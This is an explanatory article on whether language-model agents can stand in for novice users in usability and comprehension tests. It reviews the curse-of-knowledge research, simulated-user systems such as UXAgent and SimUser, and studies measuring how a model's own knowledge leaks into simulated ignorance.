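# Can language models simulate novice users for usability and comprehension testing?

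## Testing with people who do not know the product

In a usability test, people who did not build a product use it to carry out set tasks while a researcher watches. In a comprehension test, people read a text and then answer questions about it. Both tests need participants who lack the designer's or author's knowledge, and recruiting, scheduling and paying them takes time and money. Researchers and companies have therefore begun to use language models instead, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The model, called a simulated user, is given a description of a person and acts as that person, clicking through screens, answering questions or commenting aloud.

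Suppose a designer runs a usability test of his language-learning app with a newcomer. The app has a row of icons along the bottom of the screen, and one of them, a compass, opens the full catalogue of lessons. The newcomer has to find a lesson on ordering food and drink, a task that Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, set for the users of a real app. She taps the icon for reviewing old lessons, then her profile, then scrolls up and down the start screen, but she never touches the compass. The designer has looked at that icon every day for a year, and it had not occurred to him that anyone would have to learn that it means "all lessons".

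### What the tests measure

The researcher can record whether the newcomer finished the task, how long she took, what errors she made and which screens she visited, and can compare her path with the shortest correct one. Many researchers also ask participants to think aloud, saying what they are looking at, what they expect and why they tap where they tap. The path and the spoken remarks help researchers find the failure points, which are the screens or steps where users become confused, choose wrongly or give up, and understand why users fail there. When Zhong and colleagues had ten people work through six tasks in each of two mobile apps, the completion rate was 88.2 percent and the sessions revealed ten potential failure points. A designer can use those points as a list of things to fix, but can do little with the completion rate alone.

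The main measure in a comprehension test is the share of readers who answer each question correctly. The readers have to come from the text's real audience, because someone who already knows the subject can answer without understanding the text. The design agency Mule Design describes a healthcare organisation that had shown its patient information only to a panel of medical specialists. The instructions were accurate, but patients could not make sense of them. The specialists would presumably have passed any comprehension test on that material, so the organisation could not have used their scores to judge whether patients understood it.

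Asking newcomers how well they expect to do with a product is a poor substitute for watching them use it. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, found that people who had just tried a new product underestimated how quickly they would learn to use it.

### The curse of knowledge

Designers who imagine a newcomer instead of testing with one tend to do badly. The usual explanation is the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something misjudge what people who do not know it will think or do. In the standard demonstration, from the economics paper *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students a page of financial history and analysts' commentary on each of eight companies and asked them to predict the company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students then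 saw the same pages with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and earned money if they could estimate the first group's average prediction to within 10 percent. The first group had never seen the actual figure, so the right strategy was to disregard it.

Camerer and colleagues express the failure to do so as a single number, w:

estimate = w × (actual figure) + (1 − w) × (first group's average prediction)

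When w is 0, an informed student estimates the uninformed group's prediction exactly, and when w is 1, the student answers as though everyone knew the actual figure. As a hypothetical example, if the uninformed group predicted $3.00, the company earned $4.00, and an informed student put the group's prediction at $3.40, w would be 0.4. In the experiment, the informed students' estimates were biased towards the actual figure. Two other groups, who had not seen the actual earnings, made the same estimates without this bias, which is good evidence that knowing the earnings caused it.

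The page on Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, suggests how this happens. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. To a student who knows the 1980 figure, the remark about the acquisition stands out as a clue that any careful reader would use, but a student who doesn't know the figure has no particular reason to notice the remark. Similarly, the compass icon looks like a clear clue to someone who already knows what it stands for.

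A later experiment is closer to interface design because it tests whether people notice something on a screen. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, showed 66 students short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one pair, the only difference was the shadow of a helicopter. Without a hint, 20 percent of the students spotted the change. When students had no hint, they guessed on average that 30 percent of their uninformed classmates would spot it, but when the instructions had told them the answer, they guessed 58 percent. The 13 students who found the difference unaided guessed 63 percent. The bias therefore also affects people who find the answer themselves, so working out a layout unaided does not protect a designer from it.

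The best-known illustration is Newton's 1990 tapping study, in which people tapped the rhythm of familiar songs on a table and others tried to name them. Rae-Dupree (2007) reported in *The New York Times* that the tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120. Hinds (1999) used an actual product, asking people with varying experience of a telephone device to predict how long novices would need to learn the basics. According to the training company OpenSesame, these included tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the experts predicted less accurately than people with a moderate amount of experience. This matters in practice because an expert usually writes the manual.

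### Whether anyone can correct for it

People who know something can correct only partly, if at all, for the bias their knowledge creates when they predict what uninformed people will think. Camerer and colleagues paid one group of informed students for accuracy, and paid another group while also telling them the right answer after each guess. The feedback made no difference to the bias. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the uninformed group's predictions, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, list other remedies that failed in earlier research: explicit warnings about the bias, instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective, and rewards and penalties in accounting decisions.

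Feedback helped slightly more in a study by Loewenstein and colleagues, though on a different task. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the guesses of an informed or an uninformed predictor. After several rounds in which they learned how few people had spotted the change, the share choosing the informed predictor dropped to 19 percent. They had learned to distrust the informed predictor, but this doesn't show whether they could have made a better prediction themselves.

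Tullis and Feder's own experiments help explain why the bias is so hard to correct. In the first, 131 students went through three rounds of answering 40 trivia questions, seeing the correct answers, and estimating what percentage of other students would know each answer without having studied it. Tullis and Feder compared these estimates with the scores of 100 students who had answered the questions without studying. They measured calibration, which is whether the average estimate matches the average result, and resolution, which is whether the estimates separate hard questions from easy ones. Both got modestly worse between the first round and the third. Later experiments reduced the students' reliance on their own new knowledge, but accuracy did not improve. Tullis and Feder conclude that the students lacked useful cues about what novices know. In the first round, a student's own struggle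 with a question was such a cue, and learning the answer removed it.

This finding suggests that telling an expert, whether a person or a language model, to set their knowledge aside may not fix the problem. A person who succeeds still has to find out what novices think, and the obvious way is to observe them.

The curse of knowledge has limits. Loewenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which knowing the answer to a trivia question often helped people predict how others would do, because a surprising answer suggests that few people will get it. This seems to conflict with Tullis and Feder's findings, though perhaps less than it first appears, because an answer surprises people only once and Tullis and Feder's students saw each one three times. Loewenstein and colleagues limit their own claim to problems that require an insight or noticing something hard to see, where the solution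 looks obvious once someone has it. Finding the right icon on an unfamiliar screen seems to be such a problem.

### Three kinds of not knowing

Novices can lack different kinds of knowledge, so different tests call for different participants. Some novices do not know the subject. A first-time borrower reading a loan agreement may not know what an interest rate cap is, even if the website is easy to use. Others know the subject well but not the product's conventions. An experienced accountant, for example, may fail to find the export button in a new accounting package. A teenager who has used many apps but never borrowed money is likely to know common app conventions but little about finance, and would be a poor choice for testing the accountant's software.

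The remaining kind of ignorance is not knowing that one is mistaken. An observer can see when a user realises she is lost, because she goes back, asks for help or gives up, but a user with a false belief carries on happily and reports that she has finished. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a finding that half of the high-technology gadgets that customers return as malfunctioning are in perfect working order. Those customers had wrongly concluded that the device was broken. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a starker case, in which native Mandarin speakers talked in Chinese to Americans who knew none. The speakers overestimated how much the listeners had understood, even when they knew that the listeners had no Chinese, and the listeners also greatly overestimated their own understanding. Simply asking those listeners whether they followed would have misled a researcher. Comprehension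 tests therefore include questions about the content, and usability researchers compare what a participant did with what she believes she did.

Simulating a user who lacks a fact is different from simulating one who holds a false belief. A model response such as "I'm not sure what this icon does" at best simulates the lack of knowledge.

### The cognitive walkthrough

Researchers can also look for these troubles step by step, without waiting for them to surface in a full test. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task one screen at a time to judge whether a new user would manage it. Screenshots of an early prototype are enough, with a facilitator producing the next screen after each choice. Zhong and colleagues give four questions for each step, and the compass icon shows how they differ:

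1. Will the user be trying to do the right thing? The newcomer has to be looking for a catalogue of lessons, and she may instead expect the app to serve her the next lesson by itself.
2. Will she notice that the correct action is available? The compass might be too small or too faint, or below the part of the screen she is looking at.
3. Will she connect that action with the result she wants? She may see the compass perfectly well and take it for a map.
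4. After acting, will she see that she has made progress? If the compass opens a page headed "Discover", she may think she has gone wrong and turn back.

A "no" to any of these questions marks a point where the user may fail, and each needs a different fix. For example, making an icon bigger doesn't help a user who mistakes it for a map.

The evaluators may be real users or experts standing in for them. Experts are easier to recruit, but to answer the second and third questions they must make predictions about people who know less than they do, a task Camerer's students did badly. For a long time, automation did not help. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2001 review of about 110 usability methods, only a third of which had any automated support. For the cognitive walkthrough, that support was only note-taking software. Attempts to simulate the user required formal descriptions of the interface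 and of human performance, which were slow to build and maintain for anything complicated. Given a screenshot, a current language model can propose a next tap and a reason for it without that preparation.

### Three jobs for a language model

A team can give a model one of three jobs in this process, and published claims about "AI user testing" often conflate them. The model can play the novice, with its taps and answers as the data. It can predict, speaking as itself, where novices will fail, much as Camerer's informed students did. Or it can inspect the design as an expert, checking it against general principles of good interfaces, as human specialists do in heuristic evaluation. Knowledge helps a model inspect a design. It also helps a model predict where novices will fail, but it can bias those predictions. A model playing a novice has to avoid using most of what it knows. Success at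 one job is therefore weak evidence about the others. Zhong and colleagues had models both play the user and predict users' trouble, and got noticeably different results from the two.

Simulating a novice is the hardest of these uses to justify. Camerer's students had to ignore only one number per company, and they could not. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of text, very likely including explanations of what a compass icon usually means, and any of this may affect how the simulated newcomer behaves. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent that navigates an interface too successfully may miss the problems that human users would meet.

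The question is whether a model that knows far more than the person it plays can make that person's errors in the right places and at the right rate. Tullis and Feder measured both kinds of accuracy, and a simulation can have one without the other. Suppose 12 percent of real users fail a task, nearly all of them at the compass. A simulated user that fails 12 percent of the time, but on randomly chosen screens, has the right failure rate but would lead the designer to fix the wrong things. One that fails only at the compass, but in half of all runs, identifies the problem but makes it look about four times as common as it is.

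## How a language model is set up to play a user

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it use a website, developers connect it to a program that describes the current page to the model, prompts it for an action, carries out the action in a browser and then describes the resulting page. Researchers call a model run this way an agent. An agent can differ at each of these steps from a newcomer, who has only the screen, her own memory and limited patience.

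The main example here is a system for testing websites, which Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built at Northeastern University, Amazon and the University of Notre Dame and describe in *UXAgent*. A longer paper on the same system, *UXAgent* (2025), reproduces the instructions that the model receives.

### Writing the persona

A researcher using UXAgent provides one example persona and a target mix of people, such as equal numbers in each of five income brackets. The program draws an age, a gender and an income range, then has a language model write a matching persona. It also shows the model a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example, so that the new ones aren't all modeled on the first. The published sample is Michael, a 42-year-old marketing manager in San Francisco who earns $75,000, researches his purchases thoroughly and wants a large inflatable spider for Halloween.

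Michael's description covers his savings, hobbies and taste in shirts, but not which websites he has used or which icons he would recognise, and those details matter most in a test with novices. SimUser, an earlier system that simulates people using a smartwatch app, came closer to covering them by having the model rate each simulated user on five-point scales for traits such as the need for magnification and experience with mobile apps. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, simply told some agents that they were first-time users of the website and others that they used it often. In 29 paired comparisons, 25 percent of the first-time users' thoughts were negative, against 15 percent of the experienced users'. The instruction changed what the agents said, but the result doesn't show that it changed what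 they could work out about the site.

Developers can also enforce a trait instead of describing it. Automattic's *When AI Takes the User Test* (2026) presents an in-house browser extension in which a keyboard-only persona cannot click or hover and has to navigate with Tab, Enter and the arrow keys. The model cannot bypass this restriction. Developers have no equally simple way to remove a model's knowledge of what a compass icon usually means.

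### Showing the model the page

UXAgent's program reduces each page to simplified HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. It keeps the text, links, buttons and form fields, and discards the images and visual layout. It can also expand a bare "4.2" into "Rating: 4.2 out of 5 stars", and it gives every button a name that reflects its place in the code, such as "product.add_to_cart". The model receives this HTML and a list of everything it can click.

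If the language app's code labeled the compass button "all lessons", a model reading the code would learn what the button does without having to interpret the icon. An icon that is too small or too faint wouldn't affect the model either, because it never sees the icon. A simulated user that reads a list of every button therefore gives a designer very little evidence about whether a newcomer would notice the right one.

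The written instructions widen the gap between the model and someone looking for a jacket, who skims the page. They tell the model to read the page from top to bottom and to "WRITE EVERY DETAIL", so that a blind person could understand all of it.

SimUser handled the icon problem more carefully. It used one agent to play the user and another to describe each screen to it. The describing agent was not allowed to interpret what it described, so it had to report an icon that "looks like a heart", not a heart-rate icon. SimUser also used a separate image model to predict which parts of a screen draw the eye, and added the predictions to the description.

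Newer systems also supply a screenshot. *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents, which ran on GPT-5, a numbered map of the page's clickable elements and an annotated picture of the page. *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI* (Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called vizron that does much the same and lets the agent act only on what is visible in the current part of the page. These agents can see the compass, though they may still learn its meaning from any label in the code. Holter and colleagues also found that their agent had difficulty recognising subtle visual cues and was poorly suited to judging whether a page looks appealing.

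Chowdhury and colleagues compared their own screenshot-based system with UXAgent on the websites of large British banks and fashion retailers. In a task to find the nearest bank branch, the recommendations drawn from UXAgent's session described the distance to the branch as "prominently shown", although a person would have had to scroll down to see it. Overall, another language model, which Chowdhury and colleagues had checked against three human annotators, judged 45 percent of the recommendations from the screenshot-based sessions useful, against 24 percent from UXAgent's. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the screenshots, but the bank error is hard to explain except by UXAgent's lack of them.

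### Choosing an action and carrying it out

UXAgent runs two loops at the same time. In the fast loop, the model notes what is on the page, updates a written plan that marks the next step, and turns that step into a command, which a browser-automation program carries out. The agent can click, type, type and submit, clear a field, go back or end the session, but it cannot scroll or hover. Each step takes about eight seconds. In the slow loop, the model draws lessons from recent events and produces stray thoughts, such as what to have for dinner. Both go into the agent's memory, where they may influence the next plan.

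The planning instructions also advise the model to use short search terms without size or colour, to choose options before adding a product to the cart, and never to return to a product it has rejected. These rules presumably keep sessions from stalling, but each one prevents something a real shopper might do. If a newcomer types "woman's jacket red medium" and gets no results, she has exposed a weakness in the shop's search that a simulated shopper told to avoid such searches is unlikely to find.

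UXCascade has a related problem because Holter and colleagues tell all their agents to focus on usability concerns while they browse, which mixes playing a user with inspecting the design. Real shoppers trying to buy a T-shirt notice the design mostly when it gets in their way.

Arends and colleagues describe the clearest conflict between completing the task and staying in character. When vizron played a senior citizen, the simulated user might remark on the small text and complicated screen, but the agent still moved smoothly on to the next best option. In their trial runs, personas had no useful effect on the route through the site. They attribute this to competing instructions. Both vizron and UXCascade rely on Browser-Use, an open-source library for operating a browser, and the agent follows its standing instructions to progress efficiently towards the goal over the persona's human limitations.

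Vizron's agent picks its action before it produces the remark, and the remarks feed into later remarks. This order is probably one reason a complaint about small print has little chance of slowing the next click. In the redesign that Arends and colleagues plan, the persona part of the system would choose and state the next action, and Browser-Use would only work out how to perform it.

Other developers train the model further instead of changing its instructions. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes training meant to bring the agents' navigation and usability scores closer to those of real users.

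### Memory, spoken remarks and interviews

UXAgent stores every observation, plan, action and thought as a dated sentence. Before each step it retrieves the sentences with the highest scores:

score = (importance × w₁ + relevance × w₂ + recency × w₃) × w₄

Importance is the model's rating of how closely the item relates to the shopper's goal. Relevance is how similar the item is in meaning to the current situation. Recency is e^(−age), so it falls from 1 for a new item to 0.37 after one unit of time and 0.05 after three. The first three weights differ between the loops. The fast loop gives more weight to recency, and the slow loop gives more to relevance. The fourth weight, w₄, depends on the type of memory.

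This imitates forgetting only in part. An old item, such as a jacket's listing, may go unused for a while, but it can be retrieved word for word, including the price and delivery date, if it becomes relevant again. A person who saw the jacket six screens ago may remember only that it was blue and cost about $100.

Simulated users largely lack fatigue and time pressure. A persona prompt can describe someone as tired or in a hurry, and SimUser's scenarios include noisy gyms and rainy runs, but the model processes the tenth page as thoroughly as the first. The length of a session also doesn't indicate how long a person would need. Each step in UXCascade takes 20 to 30 seconds, which is computing time rather than hesitation. Its sessions stop after 25 steps, a limit that Holter and colleagues chose partly to control cost and that isn't based on users' patience.

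UXAgent's stored thoughts also serve as its think-aloud remarks. In the published sample, a simulated shopper worries about money and finding a job, and then reports, "The action to search for 'woman's jacket' was successful". The worries could come from a person, but the report reads like an entry in a program's log. The instructions give "I don't like this website's design" as an example of a suitable thought, so a researcher who finds that complaint in the results can't be sure the website prompted it.

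After a session, the researcher can interview the simulated user. UXAgent loads the persona and the full record of the session into a chat window, where the researcher can ask why the shopper chose a product, have it fill in a questionnaire or show it a picture of a new design. The model has the complete record to draw on, while real participants reconstruct their reasons from patchy memory. But the model's answer is new text written to fit that record, and may not describe what produced the click. Simulated users have the clear advantage that a developer can clear their session memory and start again, whereas a person can meet a product for the first time only once, as Arends and colleagues note.

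### What the evaluations measured

Lu and colleagues told 60 simulated shoppers to buy a jacket in WebArena, a mock online shop that researchers use to test agents. Forty-five bought something, and the sessions averaged about nine steps. Five user-experience (UX) researchers then examined the recordings and logs and interviewed the agents, as if they were running the study themselves. On five-point scales, they rated the data 3.0 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness, and the interview tool 4.8. They called the data "very detailed" and said that "real human [users] won't think like that". Lu and colleagues reply that the agent does rank its observations by importance, but the UX researchers saw the list without the rankings. The missing rankings may be part of the reason, but the agent had also been told to record every detail, so it was likely to record too many.

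These scores are opinions about plausibility, because no real shoppers did the same task. Lu and colleagues report that spending rose with income, but the averages for the five brackets, from poorest to richest, were $28, $16, $55, $41 and $75, with about a dozen simulated shoppers in each. One of the researchers worried that even a real pattern in such data could reflect the model's stereotypes. Another noticed that most of the shoppers called Jake had bought a jacket and began to analyse this, although the program had assigned the names at random. The same researcher found something more useful in the log of a non-binary shopper, who searched for a "unisex jacket", looked at a women's jacket and left without buying anything. This gives the shop a reason to check whether it stocks enough unisex jackets, but not an estimate of how often real customers leave for that reason.

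Holter and colleagues compared how many usability problems professionals found with UXCascade and with human feedback. They built a mock T-shirt shop, planted 17 problems in it and asked eight professionals to find them. Each professional explored the shop unaided for seven minutes, then spent ten minutes with UXCascade and ten with a spreadsheet of comments from ten ordinary users, in varying order. They found an average of 2.87 problems with UXCascade and 2.63 with the spreadsheet, or 23 and 21 across all eight professionals. Holter and colleagues conclude that the tool performs on a par with human feedback. A difference of two problems is too small to show that either is better. The comparison is also between a purpose-built analysis tool and a plain spreadsheet, so it measures how well professionals work with each. It doesn't show whether the agents ran into the same trouble as the ten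 users.

Several of the professionals doubted that the agents behaved like real people. Yet some accepted UXCascade's findings at face value while double-checking the human comments, possibly because the tool presented its findings more neatly. In a separate pilot comparison, the agents varied much less than people in what they clicked and explored.

SimUser's evaluation comes closest to measuring fidelity. Its developers had 24 students and 24 older adults use two versions of a simple running app on a smartwatch, and ran 40 simulated sessions for the same groups and versions. Overall, 80 percent of the human feedback had a counterpart in SimUser's output. The share ranged from 35.7 percent for students' comments on how to operate one version to 100 percent for a few categories. One of those, older adults' comments on how the other version was organised, contained only 11 comments.

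The coverage figure reflects what SimUser missed, but carries no penalty for the 45.5 percent of its feedback that matched nothing any participant had said. Some of these extra suggestions were sensible, such as emergency help for a runner with high blood pressure. Others may have been clutter, and a designer with no human data could not tell which problems real users would have. SimUser also tended to suggest more sounds and vibrations, although nearly half of the participants were content without them and eight students strongly disliked the idea of sounds in public. The 21 designers who assessed the tool after a video demonstration all saw value in it, but they were judging whether the feedback would help them, not whether users would have given it.

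The developers of all these systems say simulation should not replace human participants. Lu and colleagues propose using UXAgent to pilot a study, so that researchers can find flaws in the study before real people take part. They point out that some groups, such as older adults, are hard to recruit, so a researcher may not get a second chance to test with them. Holter and colleagues see UXCascade as an aid to early design work, and Arends and colleagues recommend a final test with human users.

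A pilot can succeed even if the simulated users behave much less like real ones than a usability test requires. While reviewing the simulated shoppers, one of the five researchers noticed that the study recorded only how many actions each person took, and proposed recording what kinds of action they were. This omission was a flaw in the study whether or not any customer shops the way the agents did.

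## Whether a model can act without what it knows

An agent told that it is a first-time user complains more about a website, but it may still know what every icon means. If it taps a compass icon at once because its training text explained such icons, the designer will conclude that novices understand the icon. Researchers call it knowledge leakage when the model's own knowledge affects the answers or actions of a simulated person who could not have that knowledge.

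### The argument that a model cannot "unknow"

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call the competence paradox. Developers train models to be broadly capable and to correct their own mistakes, then ask them to play someone who is neither capable nor self-correcting. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it learned in training, so expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a beginner. Its mistakes then tend to look like an expert's solution with a slip added, whereas a real beginner's mistakes often come from a stable misunderstanding. The paper is about simulated school students, but the argument also applies to novice users.

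A child who believes that a longer decimal is always a bigger number will say that 0.125 is more than 0.3 and that 0.45 is more than 0.6, and she will get 0.75 against 0.5 right for the wrong reason. A model that simply answers two thirds of such questions wrongly could match her score without helping a teacher find out what she misunderstands.

Yuan and colleagues therefore want developers to treat simulation as generating text within an explicit knowledge boundary, which separates what the simulated person could know at a given moment from what only the model knows. For the newcomer to the language app, the boundary includes the words on the screen, the conventions of other apps she has used and whatever she has seen since opening this one, but it excludes what the compass does until she taps it. Within this boundary, the simulated person has to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant,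 even when the question is reworded, and otherwise perform at the person's normal level, without expert shortcuts or random failures.

They also propose five labels, E0 to E4, for how fully a developer has specified all this. At E0 the developer has specified nothing about what the learner knows. E1 is a fixed list of knowledge, E2 is a list that grows with the curriculum, E3 is an explicit model of the learner's misconceptions, and E4 is a model fitted to records of real learners. Michael, the simulated shopper, seems to belong at E0 because his description covers his savings and hobbies but not the websites he has used.

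The label would make claims about simulated novices easier to compare, but it doesn't keep a model within the boundary its developer has written down. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments. Their premise also proves less than it may seem to.

### People who pretend not to know

An actor playing Romeo knows that Juliet is only asleep, but he drinks the poison anyway. Likewise, a model's knowledge undermines its simulation of a novice only if that knowledge changes how the model behaves.

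Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested how well ordinary people can pretend not to know something, as an actor does. They had 1,001 adults play either Battleship, on a small grid, or Hangman. Each person played five normal games and five in which they knew the solution from the start, with a bonus for playing as though they didn't. In Battleship, people took an average of 16.1 guesses when pretending and 15.9 in real games. This comparison excludes 20 people who went straight to the ships. In Hangman, people made about one more wrong guess when pretending than in real games, but they made more wrong guesses on the words that real players found harder. They also slowed down at moments when a real player would have been unsure. Other participants who watched replays of the games told pretence from real play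 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

The imitation had flaws that these judges missed. Pretend games resembled each other too closely, and Battleship pretenders exaggerated their pauses. The clearest flaw appeared when players had to finish a half-solved Hangman puzzle, a fruit with the letters _A_A_A. Of the people who didn't know the answer, 90 percent guessed B or N, presumably with "banana" in mind. Pretenders did so 78 percent of the time when they knew the answer was BANANA, but only 29 percent of the time when they knew it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P but didn't realize that, without the answer, they would have thought of a banana.

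Mazor and colleagues attribute most of these errors to people's simplified picture of their own thinking, not to a failure to suppress the answer. The difference matters less to a designer, because either way the players' guesses depended on a word they were supposed not to know, and so misrepresent how an ignorant player would guess.

The actor objection is therefore partly right, because people who know the answer can come close to behaving as if they didn't. But the experiment also shows that a convincing performance is weak evidence that the knowledge had no effect. Judges did no better than chance at spotting the pretender, while a simple statistical classifier using three summary measures succeeded in 72 percent of Battleship pairs. Realism ratings, like those five researchers gave UXAgent's shoppers, can't establish whether knowledge leaked, because that requires comparing the pretence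 with the behavior of people who really don't know.

### Pretended and real ignorance in the same model

Language models are ignorant of events after their training data end. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used this to compare real ignorance with simulated ignorance. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the training data of any of the nine tested models ended, and the outcomes of the other 276 came after the training data of all nine had ended. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If a model could follow this instruction, it would forecast both sets about equally well.

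They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for something that happened scores 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen than on the others. The instruction closed 48 percent of that gap.

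Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were probably not much harder. A comparison of two models is more convincing. The training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 covered the last months of 2024, while that of GPT-5.1 stopped in September. DeepSeek did better on questions about those months, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers were in neither model's training data. This is hard to explain unless DeepSeek kept using what it had learned about those months after being told to ignore it.

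A model told to ignore a fact is more likely to use it anyway when the question doesn't ask about it directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models that were told to answer as of an earlier date. When a question asked directly about something that had since changed, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5 percent of the time. When the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention, they did so only 19.2 percent of the time. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. Watching where a simulated newcomer taps is an indirect test like the Olympics question, whereas asking her whether she knows the compass icon is a direct one.

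Better instructions help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff date and then recall a relevant fact and its year. This raised the share of indirect questions answered correctly from 50.5 to 66.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 39.0 to 58.6 percent for Llama 3.3, which still leaves a third or more wrong. The rates also depend heavily on which questions researchers include. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14 percent of the indirect questions in the earlier study and on 57 percent in Asai and colleagues' study, which kept only questions that every model answered correctly when given no cutoff.

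Whether reasoning helps is less clear. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its correct answers on the indirect questions to 25.1 percent, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. But in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on about 70 percent of such questions, compared with about 14 percent for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found slightly larger gaps in reasoning models than in others. These results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A model can change its answer when told to and still forecast better than a model that lacks the knowledge. A simulated novice has to meet the stricter standard of doing no better than a model that lacks it.

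### Real items and invented look-alikes

Researchers can score forecasts against actual outcomes. Many user studies instead ask for opinions, such as how safe a product seems or how likely the participant is to buy it, which have no correct answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) devised a way to detect leakage in such ratings in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*.

Lee and colleagues chose 178 obscure but real items from six areas, including food additives, household chemicals and brands. The public record was favourable for 88 of them and unfavourable for 90. They gave each item an invented twin with a similar-looking name that suggested the same kind of thing. For example, the twin of psyllium husk was "Psyllyer humb". To make sure that the models had no stored knowledge of the twins, they generated 1,158 candidates and threw out 697 because at least one model in the study answered that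 it recognised them.

A model then played a person with little knowledge of the area and rated both items on a 7-point scale. The same persona rates both under the same instructions, so any general tendency to rate high or low should cancel out. If the two names are otherwise alike, any remaining difference comes from what the model knows about the real item. Lee and colleagues collected 145,560 ratings in all from five endpoints (model versions that companies sell access to), three from the GPT-5.6 family and two from Gemini 3.5.

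In the main condition, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item, but the models still rated favourable real items 0.32 points above their twins (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive at all five endpoints, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. Two other conditions omitted that statement and instead asked the model, either before or after the rating, whether the persona knew the item. Lee and colleagues kept only the trials in which it answered no, and the differences were 0.39 and 0.47.

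In a separate check on 24 of the real items, two of the models were asked directly, after the same statement of ignorance, whether they knew the item. Each model answered 96 times, and neither ever claimed to know an item.

A third of a point is small compared with the effect of the knowledge on expert personas, which were free to use it. They rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones, so most of the model's knowledge stayed out of the novices' ratings. The leak looks larger in another comparison. When the question about recognition came after the rating, novices gave the twins of favourable items 3.37 on average and the real items 3.89, while experts gave the real items 5.51. The novices' ratings of the real items were thus about a quarter of the way from their ratings of the twins to the experts' ratings. This is roughly comparable to a w of 0.24 in the experiment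 by Camerer and colleagues, although the ratings here include trials in which the model claimed to know the item.

### Familiarity and facts

If the models' knowledge leaks, unfavourable real items should score below their twins. They scored 0.08 points higher on average, and the interval included zero. Taken alone, this would suggest that only favourable knowledge leaks. Lee and colleagues then split the results by area, using d_pos for the average difference between favourable real items and their twins, and d_neg for the same difference among unfavourable items.

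| Area | d_pos | d_neg | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

The last two columns separate two things that could leak. A model may treat a real item as familiar, which would raise its rating whatever the record says. It may also use the facts in the record, which would raise the rating of a good item and lower that of a bad one. If familiarity adds f points to every real item, and the facts add s points to good items and take s points from bad ones, then:

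d_pos = f + s and d_neg = f − s

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives f, and subtracting and halving gives s. Lee and colleagues call the results F and S:

F = (d_pos + d_neg) / 2

S = (d_pos − d_neg) / 2

For household chemicals, F is (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140 and S is (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425, so the facts have the larger effect. A persona that has supposedly never heard of a chemical rates it as safer if it is safe and as more dangerous if it is dangerous. For brands the pattern is reversed, with F at 0.568 and S close to zero. Real companies, including those with a bad record, score about half a point higher than invented ones.

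The difference may come from the rating question. Household chemicals were rated for safety around the home, which is what the unfavourable record is about. Brands were rated for how likely the persona was to buy from the company, which a bad record affects less directly. Lee and colleagues formed this explanation after seeing the results, and they can't tell whether the question or the items produced the pattern, because each area had its own of both.

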